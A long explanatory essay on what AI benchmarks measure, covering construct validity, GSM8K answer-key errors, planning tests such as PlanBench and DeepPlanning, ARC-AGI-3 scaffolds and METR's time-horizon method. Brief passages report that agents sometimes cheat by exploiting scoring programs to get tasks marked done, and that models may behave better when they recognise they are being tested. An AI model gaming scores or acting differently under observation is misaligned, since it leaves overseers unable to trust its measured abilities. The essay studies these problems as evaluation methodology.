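# What current tests of AI models measure: long-horizon planning, reasoning under uncertainty and resistance to deception

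## How a test score becomes a claim about a broad ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out work on a computer. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose products. Regulators use benchmarks too. As Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act mentions them as an indicator of whether a model poses systemic risk.

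People read benchmark scores mainly to learn whether a model can carry a plan through weeks of work, whether it can recognize when it may be wrong, and whether it will mislead them or be deceived by someone else. Researchers can't measure these things directly, so they choose tasks that seem to require the ability, count the successes, and infer the ability from the count. The score alone doesn't show whether that inference is sound.

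### From a soda problem to "reasoning"

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a chain that starts with a phenomenon, the ability of interest. A task stands in for the phenomenon, a metric turns performance on the task into a score, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the model has to work out how many are left. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer questions like this one. The metric is exact match, which means a program compares the model's final number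 with an answer key. The claim is usually some version of "this model can reason".

The ability a test is meant to measure may be poorly defined. Cobbe and colleagues trace the difficulty of their problems both to interpreting the question and to reasoning through the steps, so a low score could come from poor reading or poor reasoning. Researchers also disagree about what "reasoning" means. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI and turned out to have almost no shared definition of the word. Psychologists speak of a jingle fallacy when people treat two things as one because they have the same name. A test of word problems and a test of legal argument can both be called tests of "reasoning" without having much else in common.

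A test score can overstate a model's ability if the model has seen the problems before. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is public, and training text comes largely from the internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style and compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to show bigger drops, which suggests memorization. But the strongest models of the time barely dropped, and even the worst affected still solved many of the new problems.

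A model's accuracy may also depend on how a problem's text is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. Models from mid-2024 struggled with GSM-Symbolic, which puts new numbers into GSM8K-style templates, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that the leading models of 2026 no longer did.

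A score also depends on whether the answer key is correct. The solution to Tina's problem printed in Cobbe and colleagues' paper is wrong. The guests drink 22 sodas and leave 14, but the solution adds an unexplained three to the number drunk and gets 11. A program using that key would mark the right answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems had serious errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at about 5%, including a problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Leading models were scoring around 95% by then, but faulty questions didn't explain all their remaining misses. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up GSM8K and 14 other old benchmarks, they found real failures that the faulty questions had obscured.

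Exact match can err in a model's favour too, because a right number reached by bad reasoning earns full marks. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the default settings of a standard scoring program cut some models off before they had finished their working.

Even when a test's task and metric are sound, people can draw too broad a claim from the score. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported a score of 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might take that at face value, another might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and a third that it can help with high-school homework. The score supports these conclusions very unequally. Bean and colleagues seem right to conclude, similarly, that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but that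 people go wrong when they treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for things such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. There are several kinds of construct validity, and a test can have some without the others.

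| Kind | A test has it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | its tasks cover every important part of the ability | A planning test in which nothing ever goes wrong leaves out the revising of plans |
| Ecological | its tasks resemble the settings in which the ability matters | A test of whether models fall for fraud uses messages like those that real fraudsters send |
| Predictive | its scores forecast later performance | Models that did well on last year's forecasting questions also do well on this year's |
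| Convergent | its scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models whose stated confidence is accurate on medical questions are also accurate on legal ones |
| Discriminant | its scores agree less with tests of other abilities | A test of honesty does not simply rank models by general knowledge |

### Three abilities and their parts

Planning includes making a plan, executing it and revising it when something changes. A model can write a sensible schedule for moving an office but lose track of it on the third day, or keep following it after the removal firm has cancelled. Researchers can test how well a model makes plans with just a question and an answer, but testing execution and revision usually requires an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

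An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Cobbe and colleagues used a small scaffold even for GSM8K. Their models kept making arithmetic mistakes, so the researchers added a calculator that took over whenever a model wrote out a sum in a special notation. Bean and colleagues would have preferred a calculator built into the benchmark, because otherwise two laboratories can get different scores from the same model. The problem grows as tasks get longer, and it affects the time horizon, which measures how long a task an agent can finish.

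Judgement under uncertainty also has several parts. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. Forecasting is assigning probabilities to future events. Information seeking is noticing what one doesn't know and finding it out, for example by asking a customer which invoice they mean before refunding one. A model could be excellent at calibration but never ask for information it lacks.

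"Resistance to deception" can mean that a model refrains from deceiving others or that others can't easily deceive it. These two traits have little to do with each other, so an honest model may still be tricked into paying a forged bill.

Deception means causing a false belief by saying or doing something one does not take to be true or honest, which makes it hard to test. A model that answers 11 to Tina's problem because it learned the faulty solution is wrong, but it has not deceived anyone. To call a false answer deceptive, a researcher needs evidence of what the model took to be true, which an answer key does not provide. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes deception harder to test because a model may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching.

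A single average score for any of these abilities can hide that a model is strong in one part and weak in another. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers measure the parts separately.

### Why answers that a program can check dominate

Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, whose results can be marked right or wrong by a program or against an answer key. This is partly because human grading would probably cost too much at the scale of many evaluations. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, tested 4,576 models on six benchmarks with the same open software. A program also gives the same answer the same mark every time, so other people can repeat the test.

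Checkable answers are also useful for training, which is partly why GSM8K was built. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final number was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

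The method also shows what can go wrong when developers optimize for a program's score. The verifier's training data labeled solutions correct if they reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning. When the researchers used the verifier to pick from more than 400 candidates, accuracy began to fall. They suspected that the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Developers can train models on any work that a program can score, so models should improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks already contain. High scores on that work are weak evidence of how well models do work that no program can score.

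Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional approach as using text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It calls this approach obsolete because the leading models now do too well on such tests, and it recommends giving up at least one of these features. Easy grading is probably the hardest to give up, but it is possible. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human ones. Tests of long projects and deception will often need similar human judging.

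### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers in general justify the steps from phenomenon to claim. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

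About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

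These percentages are less precise than they look. Forty-six of the papers were each reviewed by two people, whose agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024, before many of today's agent tests existed. Still, no plausible correction would raise the 16% to an acceptable level. The finding about contested definitions matters most for planning, uncertainty and deception, because researchers can use these words to mean different things.

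### Human baselines and saturation

A score of 80% means little without knowing how people score. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and 32.4% of the papers in the review compared models with one. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every GSM8K problem, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement. Zhang and colleagues measured a small baseline by giving 14 people 15 minutes with each set of problems. On average, these people solved 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones, which made it unlikely that the models' scores had dropped because the new problems were harder.

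Models often pass the human baseline on a test and keep improving, so reaching that baseline does not mean the test is saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, and defines the index as exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

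The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%, their formula gives an index of about 0.76, which counts as highly saturated. With all 1,000 questions counted, the index falls below 0.001. In their own checks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changes under different settings, but most benchmarks move to a different category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of all benchmarks have saturated.

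Sometimes we can see without a formula that a test no longer separates the top models. In early 2026, Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzle tests, as one that still distinguished between models despite long exposure. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on the first version. The models may have mastered the task, or the test may be too coarse to show how they differ, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

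### One factor behind many scores

A model that scores highest on a planning benchmark may be good at planning in particular or at benchmarks in general. To distinguish between the two, researchers look at how the scores of many models correlate across many tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the standard method, which comes from the study of human intelligence. It assumes that each model's scores obey

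x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of the model's scores, and f is a shorter list of hidden quantities called factors. The table L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor influences each test, and e is the part of each score that is specific to that test. A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the scores. If models that do well on one test also do well on nearly all the others, a single factor with high loadings on every test, called a general factor, will account for most of what the tests share.

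Kearns applied the method to 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores. It also tracked the models' size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside them, and Kearns concludes that it mostly reflects size and is not an ability. When Kearns included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing, three factors of 41%, 36% and 14% replaced the single large one. But rescaling the scores without including size produced nearly the same split, so the change Kearns attributes to size seems to come from the rescaling. The new factors also predicted scores on unseen subtasks only slightly better than an older method did, and chance could explain the difference. One factor clearly dominates the raw scores, but what it represents is much less certain.

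Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in newer data from a July 2026 leaderboard. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and newer models tended to score higher on it. The four work-like benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, a plain average explained 77% of the differences between models. Using several factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. So there is some structure beyond the general factor, but not much, and detecting it depends on the method used.

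Other studies also find one large factor, with small exceptions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models, though its scores come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests. Even so, scores on one test of programming and one of hard general knowledge were almost unrelated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second component distinguished models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

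Two tests of planning or judgement may rank models similarly just because newer and larger models tend to score higher on both, as they would on a history quiz. These similar rankings can be mistaken for convergent validity, which is evidence that the tests measure the same ability. Comparing models of similar size and age helps, and so does checking whether a new test ranks them differently from an average of the old ones.

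These collections of tests can't show whether honesty follows the same general factor, because they contain hardly anything about it. BIG-Bench Hard includes a subtask called "Web of lies", but it is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

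## Planning puzzles, schedules and unfamiliar games

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program can check a finished plan by simulating it one action at a time. This makes planning one of the few broad abilities that researchers can score easily and exactly, although interpreting a high score is harder.

### A problem with three blocks

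Blocksworld is the classic planning puzzle. Some blocks stand on a table, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with blue on top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. Six actions are enough:

1. Unstack red from blue.
2. Put red down on the table.
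3. Pick up yellow.
4. Stack yellow on red.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Stack blue on yellow.

The puzzle is small but takes some foresight. The goal is to get yellow on red and blue on yellow, and a solver who rushes to achieve either part has to undo it later. Putting yellow on red first buries the blue block under both. If the solver instead starts by clearing the blue block and putting it on yellow, the yellow block is trapped and can't be moved onto red.

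A program called a validator scores the plan. It keeps a description of where every block is and checks that each action is legal before updating the description. "Stack yellow on red" is legal only if the hand is holding yellow and nothing is on red. The plan passes if the final description meets the goal. A roundabout plan can pass too, which makes a validator fairer than requiring an exact match with a reference plan.

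### Why PlanBench renamed the actions

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems like this one into a benchmark for language models. Each prompt contains the rules in English, one solved problem and a new problem for which the model must write a plan. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. PlanBench also tests whether a model can revise a plan when told that a block has unexpectedly ended up somewhere else. GPT-4 found a working new plan in 48.1% of those cases, but because the prompt included the change, the test didn't measure whether the model could detect that its old plan had failed.

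Even these modest scores could overstate a model's ability to plan. Training text contains plenty about stacking blocks, so a model might complete a familiar pattern without reasoning from the rules. PlanBench therefore includes versions in which the actions, objects and relations have misleading or random names. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, because it only manipulates symbols.

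Language models of that period did much worse when Blocksworld problems were renamed with nonsense words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the original problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones when it saw no worked example. No ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed set. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt included a translation back into blocks, so the difficulty of reading nonsense words is unlikely to explain the gap. The early models evidently relied on the familiar wording, and their ordinary Blocksworld scores were poor evidence that they could plan from stated rules.

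The same researchers tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only 23.6% of a set of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made the goal impossible, o1-preview recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote a full, useless plan in 54%.

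### Current models can solve these problems

Those results no longer describe the leading models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, box-pushing and parcel delivery. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench's main set. The models could not use tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, which are search programs built for this kind of problem, with a 30-minute limit per run.

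| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The models still solved fewer problems with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a well-known puzzle despite the random names, but this doesn't explain much of why the drop was so small. It had a net loss of seven problems across the four domains it recognised, and the same net loss across the four it never recognised.

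Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, where no classical planner solved more than 31. It solved only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where even the weakest planner solved 28. Chance also affects these counts. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with real ones. The results are ample evidence that language models can plan in this narrow sense, but a lead of 245 to 234 is thin evidence that they have overtaken classical planners, which also run on a single processor core at a tiny fraction of the cost.

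Comparisons with classical planners also depend on the choice of problems. Fast Downward, one such planner, solved all 600 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) used 48 problems chosen to strain classical planners. Fast Downward solved only 13 of them within five minutes, while GPT-5.2 solved all 48.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

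*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) came out before these results and was much more pessimistic. The team gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. A model had to write out its complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. The team analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size.

The dispute focused on two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

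Every model solved small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at around seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

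Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. Lawsen was right about the river crossing. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules, so the larger puzzles had no solution, and the test counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed at sizes well below them.

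Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks but not with 13. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models cut long lists short before reaching the limit, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have made no wrong move.

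In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. That program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication, supports one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on river crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro still broke down at around eight disks when it could solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers. On river crossings that have a solution, it easily handled up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are safe. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with three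 pairs in a boat for two, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve, so that failure did not reflect a general limit of reasoning models.

The only part of the original claim that still stands is that reasoning models in early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of moves. It is unclear whether bad planning caused those mistakes. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

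### Carrying out a plan that somebody else made

This suggests that the trouble lay in execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution by itself. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps without error.

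All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

A short calculation shows why long tasks are so unforgiving. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for t gives the number of steps H that the model can complete at that rate:

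H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s is 0.5, meaning even odds of success, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can do a task ten times as long. If the user wants a 90% chance of success, the 99% model can complete only about ten steps. The evaluation group METR also usually uses even odds as the threshold for its time horizon, but it measures human working time instead of steps.

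The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell further, and more errors made it worse. Larger models also had this problem. The researchers suspect that models trained to continue text also continue a pattern of mistakes.

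Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. If each model has a 50% chance of completing a run of that length, the formula gives accuracies of about 99.97% and 99.84% per step. A test with a few hundred separate questions could hardly detect that difference.

Outside such experiments, the assumption that nobody corrects errors probably matters most. An agent that runs its own code and sees it crash can fix the mistake, so it may get much further than the formula predicts, though it may do worse if it builds on an unnoticed mistake.

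In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tried to isolate planning by taking over some of the bookkeeping. Their puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides them into order. GPT-5 was the best of four models and solved at most 30% of 50 puzzles on the first attempt. Illegal moves were a common cause of failure, but when the researchers listed the legal moves at every turn, no model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5 got stuck in a loop every time. The researchers attribute this to weak planning. In this version, however, the model picked one move at a time and saw only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move. It had no record of earlier boards or of any longer plan, so the experiment also removed much of what a planner needs.

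### Trips and shopping carts

A Blocksworld problem includes every relevant fact, but someone planning a real trip first has to look up trains, prices and opening hours. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this searching in its benchmark, which has 120 travel tasks in both Chinese and English and 120 shopping tasks in English. The model works as an agent with search tools and a private database. For a travel task, the database holds about 7,700 records on average, and the model has to produce a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget. In a sample answer, three people take the 06:19 train from Hefei, spend two days in Nanjing and pay 2,923 yuan in total.

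Many of the constraints are global, meaning they apply to the whole plan rather than a single step. A hotel and a restaurant may each fit the budget but together exceed it. In the shopping tasks, a coupon can make the cart with the higher listed price cheaper at checkout. The designers adjust each database until exactly one best solution exists. The shopping tasks include no attempts to deceive the agent, unlike some business simulations.

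Programs score the results after another language model has converted each itinerary into a fixed format. Each travel plan gets one score for feasibility, which covers eight areas such as opening hours and correct costs, and another for meeting the traveller's requests. A stricter measure, case accuracy, counts only plans that are right in every respect. In the shopping tasks, the products in the cart must match the reference cart exactly.

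GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting came first in January 2026, with an average case accuracy of 44.6%. It got 35.0% of the trips and 54.2% of the carts completely right. With reasoning switched off, it averaged 4.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 33.9%. The ranking for shopping alone is uncertain, because Gemini 3 Flash's score is 51.7% in the results table but 60.0% in the text. These models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores don't show what the best agents can do today.

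GPT-5.2 scored 88.5% for feasibility and 83.3% for meeting requests, but only 35.0% of its trips were entirely correct. Independent failures alone would produce a gap this large, although *DeepPlanning* interprets such gaps as a sign that agents struggle to fit correct pieces into a coherent whole. If a plan passes each of the eight areas with probability 0.885 and meets the requests with probability 0.833, and the failures are independent, it passes everything with probability 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31%, which is slightly below GPT-5.2's actual result.

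Their analysis of 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence. The most common errors (153) concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping appointments or a missed combination of coupons. The agent also often overlooked unstated constraints, for instance booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some planning tests compare a model's plan with an answer key, which can contain mistakes, as GSM8K's does. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) became suspicious of Google's Natural Plan benchmark because models did well at scheduling meetings but badly at planning trips. They inspected the questions by hand and found that some scheduling questions have several valid answers, only one of which is in the key.

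The trip questions have a subtler fault, which is that their answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, and the questions don't make this clear. Under that rule, three days in Rome and four in Paris take six days, instead of the seven they take if the travel day is counted once. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure and lost marks. In the same study, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on the trips and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. Both models are capable, so a gap this wide probably reflects how they count days more than how well they plan.

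La Malfa and colleagues' own grading was also inconsistent. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan agreed with the reference. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates varied by 6.8 percentage points on average and by 12 on one task. GPT-5.4's surprisingly low score of 33.3% on renamed Blocksworld problems comes from the same judge, so it is much weaker evidence than a validator's count would be.

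### Games without instructions

Unlike the tests above, ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, does not tell the model what it is supposed to achieve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to seven controls and must work out, without instructions, what they do and how to complete a level. In one game, which *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses as an illustration, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from training text helps as little as possible.

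The score rewards efficiency. *Memento 3* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level on which people need h actions and the agent needs a:

e = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If people need 20 actions to finish a level and the agent needs 40, it scores 0.25 for that level. If it needs 200, it scores 0.01. It scores nothing for an unfinished level, and later levels count for more.

At the launch in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, while people could solve every game. The human figure is the share of games that people can solve, whereas the models' figure is an efficiency score. A model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%. The low scores showed that models were far from learning new games as efficiently as people do, but they didn't show how many levels the models could finish.

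Progress since then has been very fast. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%.

A scaffold can make such a difference partly because only moves in the game count as actions. An agent that can write and run code may build its own simulation of the game and try thousands of moves there without lowering its score, while an agent without tools has to do all this in its written reasoning. *Schema* (2026) compares the same models in three scaffolds: the official basic one, which has no tools, a coding scaffold that lets them keep notes and run programs, and the researchers' own. The researchers conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.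 However, their comparison uses public games, which anyone designing a scaffold can study beforehand.

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score can't be divided into 70 points for the model and 30 for the scaffold, because a tool for running code helps only a model that can write a good simulation. The same scaffold might add very little to a weaker model. The higher score is more useful to someone who will use the model with tools that suit it. The score with the standard scaffold is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though those conditions may still suit one developer's models more than another's.

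The choice of scaffold even affects which model appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard scaffold (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026), which puts it above GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a run of Fable in a scaffold made for it, we can't tell from these scores which model is better at working out an unfamiliar game.

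## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Employers can't use a count of moves in a grid game or block puzzle to judge what an agent could take over, because a move doesn't correspond to any amount of useful work. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. An agent's time horizon is the task length on that scale at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

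Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of this growth helped to prompt calls for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

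### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task produces a result that a program can score, typically a working function or a trained classifier.

Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

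METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They work in the same computing environment as the agents and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), may use the web but generally not AI assistants. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

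Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four successful attempts at a 20-hour task take 80 hours of skilled labour, and some attempts fail. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies mainly on an expert's estimate. The measured lengths also depend on how METR averages the times and whom it hires. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, calculates that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer, and notes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. METR also discards failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This loses some information, since a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

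Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, with a scaffold that METR chose using a separate, small set of tasks. Agents sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program to get a task marked as done without following the instructions. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR settles their scores. A missed case of cheating on a very long task could seriously distort the results, because there are few tasks of that length.

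Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A program searches for the values of h and b that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate.

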